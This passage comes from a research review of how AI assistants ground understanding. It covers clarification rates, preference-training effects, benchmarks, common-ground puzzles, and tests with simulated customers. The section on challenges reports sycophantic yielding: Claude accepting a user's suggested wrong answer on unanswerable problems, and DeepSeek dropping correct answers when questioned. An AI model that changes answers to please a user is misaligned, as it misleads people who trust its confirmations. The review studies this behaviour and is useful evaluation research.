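This puts the model and the person in the same situation in every test. But it doesn't test how the model handles the results of its own messages, because the next test uses what the person wrote instead.

The comparison yields two measures. The base rate is the share of messages that contain an act. Cohen's kappa measures whether the model and the person use the act at the same points. Its formula is κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In an invented example, a supporter writes ten messages and asks for clarification in the third and seventh.

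| Model | Clarifies in messages | Rate | Same choice as the person | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 7 | 20% | 10 of 10 | 1.00 |
| B | 2, 9 | 20% | 6 of 10 | −0.25 |
| C | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 40% | 8 of 10 | 0.55 |
| D | None | 0% | 8 of 10 | 0.00 |
| E | All ten | 100% | 2 of 10 | 0.00 |

Model B asks exactly as often as the person but misses both moments when the person asked. Its chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so its kappa is (0.6 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. Model C matches the person better, even though it asks twice as often as the person.

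### The gap in 2023

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the support chats, it asked follow-up questions in 10.8 per cent of messages, compared with 27.9 per cent for people, and it never asked for clarification. In the lessons, it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6 against 12.0 per cent), but mostly at different points (kappa was 0.17).

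People don't agree closely on when to ask either, so a low kappa is a less serious failing than it looks. When Shaikh and colleagues compared people with one another on the support chats, kappa averaged about 0.38. A model with that kappa would agree with a human supporter as closely as another person does.

Shaikh and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge feelings. In the support chats, follow-ups rose to 42.3 per cent of its messages, one and a half times the human rate, and its agreement with people on when to use them rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26. They call the improvement in agreement minimal, which seems too harsh for follow-ups, since people reached only 0.36 with one another. It seems fairer for clarification, which the model began to ask for in about 1 per cent of messages, with timing slightly worse than chance.

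### How preference training affects grounding

After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers usually train it in two more stages. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns to give the kind of answer that raters prefer when comparing two. Shaikh and colleagues put a small open model, Mistral 7B, through both stages, saved ten versions during each, and reran the support chats with every version.

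Instruction tuning had no detectable effect on agreement with people. Agreement fell as preference training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 depending on the act. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained by other researchers, two methods of training on human preferences lowered kappa by 39 and 42.5 per cent.

The training data may explain this. In the preference data for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. A rater who sees one reply at a time may well favour an answer over a question, because the benefit of the question comes later in the conversation.

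Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces grounding acts, but their Mistral results are mixed. Follow-ups became rarer, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent of messages, compared with 12.9 per cent for humans, and clarifications rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. The results better support the finding that preference training worsened the timing of these acts. That finding comes from small models and data that developers were using in 2023, so it explains how the problem could arise but doesn't show that newer models have it.

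### Who does the grounding in real chats

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, turned to logs of real use. They labelled the turns of both users and assistants, and grouped the acts by how the conversation was going:

| State of the conversation | Acts |
|---|---|
| Understanding is advancing | The next relevant turn, including acknowledgements and follow-ups |
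| Understanding is uncertain | Clarification, or an over-response that gives more than the user reasonably asked for |
| Something has gone wrong | Repair, rewording the request, or restarting in a new session within 30 minutes |

WildChat and Bing Chat are logs of people using OpenAI's models. In the third collection, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, with an average F1 of 0.75 on 108 messages that people had also labelled. Only seven of those 108 were clarifications, so its accuracy on that label is uncertain.

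The study's headline claim, that models are three times less likely to clarify than humans, compares assistants with users in the chats with models. Users clarified in 6 per cent of their turns and assistants in 2 per cent. Users also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions. But users and assistants have different jobs, and someone who has just received a long answer has more to ask about. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns.

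Other figures are stronger evidence because they compare people and models in the assistant's role. Models over-responded in 45 per cent of turns and human assistants in 5 per cent. Users made repairs in 18 per cent of their turns with models and 3 per cent with people. But the models and human assistants didn't receive matched requests, and Shaikh and colleagues accept that this makes direct comparison difficult.

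Trouble early in a chat predicted more trouble later. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a repair or another sign of failure was 12 per cent at the start and 30 per cent after another such turn. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8 and 32 per cent. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or a difficult request may cause both, so the figures don't show that preventing the first would prevent the second.

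The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict, from a user's request alone, which kind of act the user would make next. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They used its most confident correct predictions to choose 1,740 requests for a benchmark called Rifts. On each request, the assistant should clarify, ask a follow-up, or do neither. For example, "I need to remove a heart" calls for clarification.

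Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23 per cent. They were right on 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question and about 2 per cent of those that did. Roughly 24 per cent of the test requests needed no question, so an assistant that never asked anything would have scored about the same. Llama 3.1 8B rose to 54 per cent when the trained predictor decided which requests got an added instruction to ask. That gain is partly circular, because a predictor of the same kind had chosen the test requests. Some of the answer key is also debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, though many people would rather see the common causes first.

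### Asking too little and asking too much

An assistant also has to know when to stop asking. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, published in December 2025, built 6,120 short dialogues to test this. They distinguish five types of ambiguity:

- linguistic, as in "Please tell me about the seal";
- intent, as in "Help me write a report";
- contextual, as in a request for New York's weather that gives no date;
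- epistemic, as in "Recommend a good movie", which assumes a shared idea of what is good;
- interactional, which arises from the user's own replies, such as "Sort of, I guess".

A simulated user replies to the assistant's question as one of six personas: precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory, factually wrong, or unwilling to say more. The assistant should then answer the precise user and the one unwilling to say more, and ask the other four again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the ten models.

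| Model | Precise | Vague | Refusal | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 85.1 | 39.0 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 35.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 14.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 40.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 72.9 | 57.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. This holds for the opening request, which the ten models answered prematurely in 11 to 47 per cent of cases, and for Qwen 2.5 7B after a vague reply. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept asking in 63 per cent of cases after the user had given a precise reply, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking in 85 per cent of cases after the user had refused. An assistant that always asked would average 67 per cent, ahead of both Qwen 2.5 7B and OpenAI's o3.

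Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the dialogue continues. GPT-4.1, for example, drops from 78 per cent on the first turn to 56 per cent on the third. The scores by turn are hard to reconcile with the scores by persona, because Llama 3.1 8B averages 71 per cent across the personas but does not exceed 53 per cent on any turn.

Models that answer too early may still recognise the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the models often identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but also wrongly flagged many clear ones. They asked for clarification on at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions when told to answer them, and on fewer when also given relevant passages. The answering prompt may have discouraged questions, and the models were old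 for May 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

### Tests of newer models

Some newer agents do ask for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested agents on simulated office tasks with information removed and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

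*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 models in October on 48 computer tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints had been made ambiguous or removed. Each model ran inside four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and manages its tools. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of the underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, but in 26.6 per cent in the fourth, NullClaw. The same five models asked at least twice as often in NullClaw as in the other harnesses, so a low count can't be attributed to the model alone.

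Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers would have helped. For every run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's success rate on the fully specified task. When the goal was missing, this raised estimated overall success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent when every task was fully specified. When a restriction on the agent's actions was missing, estimated success rose only from 0 to 3.2 per cent, because agents rarely asked. A request that omits a restriction may give the agent no sign that the restriction exists.

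Better reasoning may not lead models to ask enough clarifying questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (July 2026) reports that nearly all models asked fewer questions than its programming tasks required. Letting them think for longer could improve the code but did not lead them to ask more.

The newer agents' higher rates of asking are not directly comparable with the 2 per cent of turns in which the older assistants clarified. The newer figures count sessions, each of which offers many chances to ask, and the researchers had removed information on purpose. The new tests also measure agents against what the task needed, and agents still ask too little. Finding out whether the gap with people has narrowed would require repeating the 2023 comparison with current models.

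### What a question is worth

A count treats every clarification as equal, but grounding theory doesn't. Traum offers a formula for the value of a grounding act:

value = importance of grounding the content × (groundedness after the act − groundedness before) / cost of the act

The importance term stands for the grounding criterion, and the cost term includes the partner's effort to understand the act. Suppose the kettle agent can confirm either the delivery address or the customer's preferred greeting. Each question would raise groundedness by 0.3 at a cost of 1, but the address has an importance of 9 and the greeting 1. The address question is then worth 2.7 and the greeting question 0.3, though each counts as one clarification.

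The right number of acknowledgements also depends on the medium. Traum reports that more than 93 per cent of substantive turns received a grounding response in spoken planning dialogues, but only 41 per cent of communications did in a mystery game that people played by typing and sharing a whiteboard.

In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give an assistant 1 point for finding out what a simulated user meant, and deduct points for the length of its messages and for useless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right meaning 84 per cent of the time with an average of 1.4 questioning turns, and scored 0.66. K2-Think V2 was right 74 per cent of the time with 4.1 turns, and scored −4.24. GPT-4.1, a much older model, matched Gemini's score with 1.2 turns.

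In product searches, Llama 4 Maverick, the best of three models, used 2.4 turns but scored almost exactly what it would have scored by recommending something at once. However, Ta and colleagues penalize the assistant for the words it uses, which can be a poor measure of the user's effort. "How wide is the window?" is a short question, but the user may have to find a tape measure to answer it.

Training can also reward models for asking useful questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models ask about every query or ask vague questions. Their method rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer. Another reward depends on whether the original query was ambiguous.

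Acknowledgements can mislead an evaluator even more easily, because they take little effort to produce. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), bare acknowledgements made up 27.1 per cent of an AI interviewer's turns and paraphrases 7.0 per cent. Participants who praised its listening pointed to the paraphrases, while others noticed that it "just kept saying, wow, that's interesting". The study had only 15 sessions, but these reactions fit Clark's view that "uh huh" is weaker evidence of understanding than a paraphrase. A request for clarification may also achieve nothing. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes AI partners that often failed to clarify even when asked.

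### Whether the counts predict anything

Defenders of counting can accept these objections and still argue that a crude measure is useful if it predicts something people care about. If clarifications matter, conversations with them should have fewer repairs later or succeed more often. Logs of real chats provide only indirect support, so a better test would randomly assign which conversations include clarifying questions.

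*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 180 people. Each person read three plans that an assistant had written for everyday decisions, such as buying and installing a smart lock. Two of the plans broke a requirement shown on the screen. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and their plans followed those answers. For the other half, the software chose between the options at random.

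People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing each plan, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group, and 76 per cent of the sound plans, compared with 61 per cent. The questions therefore seem to have made people more likely to accept plans in general, without much change in how well they told good plans from bad. Some of the increase was reasonable, since their plans suited them better.

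More worryingly, people who had answered questions were more likely to accept a faulty plan when the error was in a part that a question had covered (60 per cent) than when it was elsewhere (43 per cent). For instance, someone who was asked whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan that respected their answer but missed the one-week deadline for installation. In this experiment, more clarification went with higher user satisfaction but also with more faulty plans being accepted, so whether the results support counting clarifications depends on which outcome an evaluator checks the count against.

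## Testing whether understanding is shared, kept and repaired

A shop's agent can write "Got it, 14 Mill Street" and still send a customer's kettle somewhere else, or ask for the address again the next day. Researchers therefore test whether something has entered common ground by checking whether the partners later act correctly on what they said, whether they can refer back to it, and whether a correction lasts.

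### A puzzle that neither partner can finish alone

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (February 2026) adapts a puzzle that Gergle, Kraut and Fussell gave to pairs of people in 2013. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four blocks. The other, the Worker, has 24 blocks, many of them similar, and must rebuild the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four scored ones. The blocks in the solution stay the same while their arrangement changes, so a pair that has agreed which block to call "the spiral" can reuse the name and ignore the 20 blocks it never needs.

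In half of the pairs, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. In the other half, the Helper saw only the target pattern. Seeing the board lets the Helper check whether the Worker has understood without extra effort, because a wrong piece is visible at once. Pairs without the picture have to rely on words alone.

Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker, with ten people in each combination of role and view. The researchers counted the words each side wrote and the exact matches with the pattern. They also recorded how the partners referred to pieces, and had GPT-5.2 label each message as presenting, clarifying, repairing or accepting a reference.

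| Measure | Expected from earlier work with human pairs | Result with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches, by view | More with a shared view | More with a shared view (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001) |
| Exact matches, over the puzzles | A rise | No significant change with either view |
| Total words, by view | More with separate views | No significant difference (p = 0.65) |
| Clarifications and repairs, by view | More with separate views | Fewer with separate views, for human Helpers and AI Workers alike |
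| Human Helpers' words, over the puzzles | A fall | A fall with a shared view only |
| Vocabulary that both partners used | Growth | Shrinkage, significant with a shared view only |

With a shared view, Workers asked fewer clarifying questions as the puzzles went on, but the pairs were no more successful at the end than at the beginning, and Helpers were still making many repairs. In the tangram game, such talk declined because the pairs had settled on names. The researchers suspect that people in this study stopped asking because GPT-4.1 didn't build on their questions. One person asked "is that right?", and the model answered that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another told it to rotate a cream-coloured piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the model placed the same piece in the next puzzle.

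GPT-4.1 also wrote less over time when it was the Helper and the views were separate, which would score well on a simple word count. The researchers attribute this to a lack of grounding rather than growing efficiency. They report the trend as significant, but their statistic, F(1, 28) = 3.91, corresponds to a p of about 0.06, which is borderline.

People did adapt to the model. It referred to pieces by numbers that its software required, and human Helpers began to write "ID16" too. This resembles a conceptual pact, but an uneven one, because the person had to remember or look up which piece was number 16, while the model kept adding long descriptions to its numbers.

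No human pairs did this version of the puzzle, so the expectations come from older studies, many of which used spoken conversation. An exact match also doesn't show why a pair succeeded or failed. A pair may fail because GPT-4.1 misread the picture, and a pair with a shared view may succeed because the Helper watched the board, even if the two never agreed on what to call anything.

### Referring back to what was said

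*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, January 2026) tests common ground by asking about it afterwards, because most conversations don't end in a pattern that somebody can check. People often refer to something through its connection to something else, as in "that café near the park we went to yesterday". To understand this, a listener must remember the café, the park and the link between them.

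Mohapatra and colleagues took their dialogues from two existing collections of human conversations. In Meetup, two people move through separate rooms and try to find each other by describing what they see. In Spot the Difference, two people with slightly different pictures look for the differences. The researchers wrote 400 questions, 100 for each of four ways of referring back: by time, by place, by a property, and by something a speaker had only implied. A model reads the dialogue and answers as one of the participants.

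Questions about implied facts show why matching words isn't enough. In one Meetup dialogue, each player is in a child's room. A asks, "blue comforter and teddy bear?", and B says "nope". Later A asks whether there was a teddy bear in the child's room that A visited. The right answer is yes, because A's first question implied that A could see one. Models generally say no, apparently because their answers follow B's "nope". Ten volunteers checked a tenth of the questions, two to each question. Both gave the expected answer on 87.5 per cent of the questions checked, and at least one did on every question.

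The test also compares ways of storing common ground when a conversation is too long to keep in full. One component writes a record during the conversation, another retrieves what seems relevant, and a third answers the questions. A model judge scores the answers, and the table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B averaged over the four kinds of question.

| What the model answered from | Meetup | Spot the Difference |
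|---|---|---|
| The whole dialogue | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| A running summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
| Three excerpts, chosen by shared words | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Three excerpts, chosen by similar meaning | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| A structured record of objects, their relations, events and who mentioned them | 30.5% | 16.5% |

Short excerpts did worst, probably because the two halves of a reference often lie far apart in the conversation. The structured record did almost as well as the full dialogue on Meetup. On Spot the Difference it did slightly worse than a plain summary, because it often merged the two speakers' similar pictures into one. An agent with this fault might remember that a customer and her neighbour both ordered kettles but forget whose was cracked.

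Even when given the whole dialogue, the model answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Part of the shortfall came from the prompt. When the researchers added worked examples and told the model to keep the speakers' information separate, accuracy rose to 50.5 per cent on Meetup and 47.5 per cent on Spot the Difference. Training the model on synthetic dialogues raised accuracy to 52 and 49 per cent, barely more than the better prompt achieved. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of how the leading systems of late 2026 would perform.

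Mohapatra and colleagues also tried to train the component that writes the record, rewarding it whenever the final answer was correct. Accuracy on Meetup fell from 30.5 to 21 per cent. The reward didn't reliably reflect the quality of the record, because later components sometimes guessed correctly from a poor record or misused a good one. Judging grounding by its outcome has the same problem, since a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. These tests also don't measure how well a model builds common ground, because two people had already built it before the model started reading.

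### Yielding to correction and resisting it

Misunderstandings are normal in conversation, and people deal with them through repair. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß tested how models respond when a user challenges an answer (*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, April 2026). They used 2,511 arithmetic problems with a definite answer and 2,600 without one. One of the unanswerable problems puts minus six crayons in each of 16 rows and asks how many crayons there are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered minus 96.

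After each answer, the researchers followed up in three ways, each in a separate copy of the conversation. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure that its specific answer was correct, or suggested a different answer by asking "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was never the right answer. This produced 76,665 replies.

| Model | Answerable problems right at first | Unanswerable problems handled properly at first | Right answers to answerable problems kept after a challenge | Wrong answers to unanswerable problems put right after a challenge |
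|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% when the user suggested 36 |
| DeepSeek R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | About 20–30% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek changed its answers far more readily, which corrected many wrong ones and spoiled many right ones. How many right answers it lost is uncertain, because the paper's overall averages put DeepSeek and Mistral at only 37 and 40 per cent on answerable problems after the challenges, too low to be consistent with the retention rates above.

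Claude stuck to its answers on solvable problems, but when the user suggested 36 as the answer to unanswerable ones, it gave that number for 1,127 of them, about 43 per cent. GPT-4o showed almost no tendency to adopt the suggestion. Mistral's responses depended heavily on the user's wording. It kept 92 per cent of its right answers when the user asked about the specific answer, but only 64 per cent when the user just asked "Are you sure?" A way of correcting one assistant may therefore not work with another.

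In grounding theory, a reply to a challenge is supposed to be evidence, so repair works only if the reply depends on whether the objection is sound. If an agent always says "You're right, sorry", the customer learns nothing from its agreement, because it would have agreed anyway. Suppose she misremembers her office address as 41 Mill Street and the agent, which has 14 on record, accepts her correction. She now believes they have both confirmed 41, but the agent has only repeated her mistake. Resisting every correction fails for the same reason. If the agent always insists that it has checked, she learns nothing from that either, and a real error goes uncorrected while she assumes somebody has looked into it.

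Lachenmaier and colleagues tested only part of this. None of their challenges explained what was wrong or supplied the right answer, so a model that resisted hadn't rejected a good argument. The researchers also told models to put a final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to produce a number. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude mentioned the underlying problem in about 70 per cent of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions, and GPT-4o in about 60 per cent. A user who read the whole reply would therefore often have seen a warning that the score doesn't count. But the classifier was right only three times in four. All five models also date from 2025 or earlier.

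### What people can do after the assistant has gone

All of these tests measure success during the conversation or soon after it. People may also care about what they learn from it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence on this. In the study, people solved board-game puzzles with an AI assistant and then solved similar ones alone.

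In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. In the second, 111 played Othello with the assistant and had to send it at least five messages, while another 100 played without it throughout. The assistant was GPT-5.5, and the researchers gave it the best next move each time so that its advice would vary in form more than in quality. A panel of models labelled the acts in each message, and the researchers calculated the share of each person's messages that contained each kind of act. Thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three") and asking for the solution ("What should I do now?") stood out in the first study, so the researchers tested both again in the second.

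| Share of an Othello player's messages | Correlation with score while assisted | Correlation with later score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked for moves did better while they had help and worse once it was gone. Thinking aloud was moderately linked to players' later ranking, accounting for about 13 per cent of the variation. In Connect Four, each additional standard deviation of thinking aloud was associated with about 41 per cent higher odds of a better score when playing alone, after controlling for the assisted score and how often the person used AI. In Othello, asking for solutions no longer reliably predicted scores once the analysis included thinking aloud.

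People playing with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, the assisted group led by only a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. But those who had thought aloud in at least 40 per cent of their messages finished 1.8 discs ahead of the unassisted group, a medium-sized difference (0.59 standard deviations).

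Thinking aloud lets the assistant see how a person understands the position, so it can serve a similar purpose to the grounding acts on Traum's list, though it isn't one of them. One player wanted to take square g2 and wrote that White couldn't then take the corner. The assistant traced the diagonal that would let White take it, and the player replied, "oh i see i didnt realise diagonal counts". This player tied for the highest score in the later games, with 36 discs. Another player wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, and nothing in those five messages would have revealed a misunderstanding. That player won the assisted game narrowly and averaged 24 discs alone.

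Neither study assigned people to think aloud, so attentive players may have both talked more about the board and played better later. Li and colleagues checked whether each player's first move, made before the assistant appeared, was the best one, and asked how confident and skilled players felt. Controlling for these measures made little difference, but they barely predicted later scores even among people who never had an assistant, so they are a poor control for ability.

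To test cause and effect, the researchers replayed real messages with one feature changed. For example, a model rewrote "Would a7 be a good move now?" as "What would be a good move now?", and the assistant answered both versions with the same board and conversation history. This kind of change raised the share of replies that named the best move from 46 to 94 per cent over 149 pairs. When a question about the next move was changed to ask about the last move, the share of replies describing the board rose from 16 to 94 per cent over 32 pairs. Both effects were in the same direction for three other assistant models.

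The replay therefore shows that a person's wording changes the help they get. It doesn't show that the help changes what they learn, and it never added or removed thinking aloud, the behaviour with the strongest link to later scores. Some of the effect is unsurprising, since "How did b7 turn out?" is nearly a request for a description of the board. Li and colleagues replayed single messages because full games with simulated players had gone differently from games with people. The assistant became more likely to hand over the answer when simulated players thought aloud, but less likely when people did.

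Messages with the same label can also differ. "I'm considering G2. Does this work?" is labelled as thinking aloud, but messages like it were far more likely to get a direct answer than other thinking aloud. People who later performed better rated the assistant slightly lower for ease of use, at 4.03 out of 5 against 4.39 for the rest. A developer who relied on those ratings might remove the exchanges associated with better play.

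### How few benchmarks score grounding

Developers are unlikely to notice such trade-offs if their usual tests don't measure them. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks that people use to judge whether AI systems behave as intended. Two trained coders recorded what each benchmark measures.

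| What the benchmark might score | Explicitly | In part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Who does the work of repair | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Whether a reply helps the user check it | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Only Rifts and the puzzle benchmark score grounding explicitly. Rifts scores only the assistant's next message, so the puzzle is the only one of the 16 benchmarks that scores grounding over a whole joint task. A benchmark gets partial credit if it requires a model to use information from earlier turns but doesn't score how the model established or repaired understanding.

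These counts cover only the benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues chose for relevance and influence. Some of these, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, were never meant to examine conversation, and the sample doesn't include the tests of later reference and repair described above. The last row of the table is still relevant to Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which people who felt understood let more errors through. None of the 16 benchmarks would reward an assistant for helping people catch those errors.

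τ-bench, one of the four with partial credit, tests whether agents can serve customers while following a company's rules. Its agents have to carry information through a conversation, but the customer is another language model.

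## The User-Sim Index: comparing simulated users with people

Testing a customer-service agent requires someone to play the customer. People do this best, but *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes live testing with them as prohibitively expensive. A language model costs much less. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer played by GPT-4 cost about 23 cents per retail task, and the GPT-4o agent that served it cost 38 cents.

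A model can also play the same customer repeatedly, which lets developers measure how reliable an agent is. A person repeating the same request would soon stop behaving like someone making it for the first time. Yao and colleagues estimate the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a success rate of 75 per cent, but its estimated chance of succeeding twice out of two is 54 per cent, because only 15 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts are both successes. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was below 25 per cent.

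### A customer with a hidden instruction

τ-bench has 165 tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Each has a hidden instruction for the customer. In one, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

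The agent can't see this instruction. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and must find out what Davis wants by talking to her. When the customer model ends the conversation, software gives the agent a score of 1 or 0, with 1 only if the final database is identical to the one the designers specified and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. For Davis, those facts are the sums 54.04 and 41.64.

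This scoring works only if each instruction allows a single outcome, so the designers kept rewriting the instructions until they found no ambiguity. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a customer simulated this way can't decline the goal. Yao and colleagues also accept that the model may simulate the customer badly. In one conversation, the simulated customer approved the agent's recommended lamp without checking that it had the required features.

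An agent's score therefore depends partly on which model plays the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven simulated customers on 375 tasks from a newer version of τ-bench. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The customer had broken its instructions in 24.4 per cent of the successful conversations. The most common breach overall was giving information before the agent asked for it. This matters for training as well as testing, because some developers now train agents with simulated customers.

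Jain and Sandhu measured whether simulated customers obey their instructions. Testing whether they also behave like people requires giving people the same tasks.

### Four dimensions of behaviour

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all of τ-bench with people as the customers. "Sim2Real" is a term from robotics, where a controller that works in simulation may fail on a real machine. The paper's User-Sim Index combines six comparisons between simulated customers and people into a score from 0 to 100. Four of the six concern what the customer writes.

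| Dimension | Stated source | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Research on politeness and on how speakers adapt to one another | Words per turn; turns of three words or fewer; polite turns; turns containing a dash; turns that only acknowledge; variation in turn length within a conversation; heavy repetition of a phrase; talking like the service agent |
| Information pattern | Least collaborative effort | Share of the customer's words in the first two turns; identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses; words per turn; words in the opening turn |
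| Clarification | Grounding theory | Turns that express uncertainty; turns that express certainty; pushback ("are you sure?"); requests for clarification ("what do you mean?"); requests for information ("what is the status?") |
| Error reaction | Research on how people respond when dialogue systems go wrong | Turns that express frustration; accusatory turns; turns that change approach ("on second thought") |

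Zhou, Sun and colleagues cite Grice as well as Clark and Brennan for the information pattern, although Grice never proposed a principle of least collaborative effort.

Software does all the counting. It uses two published word lists to find polite, uncertain, certain and emotional turns, and finds most of the rest by searching for fixed text patterns. A question can count as only one of the three types of clarification, and the software checks for pushback first.

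### Scoring the distance from people

For each indicator, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compare the simulator's average, M, with the average for people, H, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 47.6. The next table applies the formula to other figures from the study.

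| Indicator | People | Simulator | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | 6.7 |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | 47.6 |
| Identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) | 70.3 |
| Uncertain turns | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | 66.7 |
| Uncertain turns | 7.3% | 3.0% (UserLM-8B) | 58.3 |
| Certain turns | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) | 17.2 |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | 61.1 |

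Only the ratio between the two averages affects the score. A simulator that does something twice as often as people gets 66.7, and so does one that does it half as often. Rare behaviours can therefore affect the score as much as common ones. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8 per cent of their turns. A simulator that never asked would get 0 for that indicator and could get no more than 80 for clarification as a whole, although someone reading a few transcripts would probably not notice the difference.

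The score for a dimension is the plain average of its indicators, so an indicator counts for more in a dimension that has fewer of them. Accusation is one of three indicators of error reaction, and politeness is one of eight indicators of style, so accusation has 2.7 times as much weight in the index as politeness. The number of words per turn counts twice, under both style and information.

Comparing averages also hides differences between customers. Suppose half of all people are polite in 30 per cent of their turns and the other half never are. A simulator that is polite in exactly 15 per cent of its turns in every conversation would score 100, though it resembles neither group. The index is therefore a weak test of the claim by Zhou, Sun and colleagues that simulators are stylistically uniform. Variation in turn length is relevant to this claim, but it is measured only within a single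 conversation.

### Calibration, ratings and the total

The fifth comparison is between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with people. Comparing the overall rates could hide errors that cancel out, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues group the tasks by difficulty and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (tasks in the group / all tasks) × |success rate with the simulator − success rate with people|

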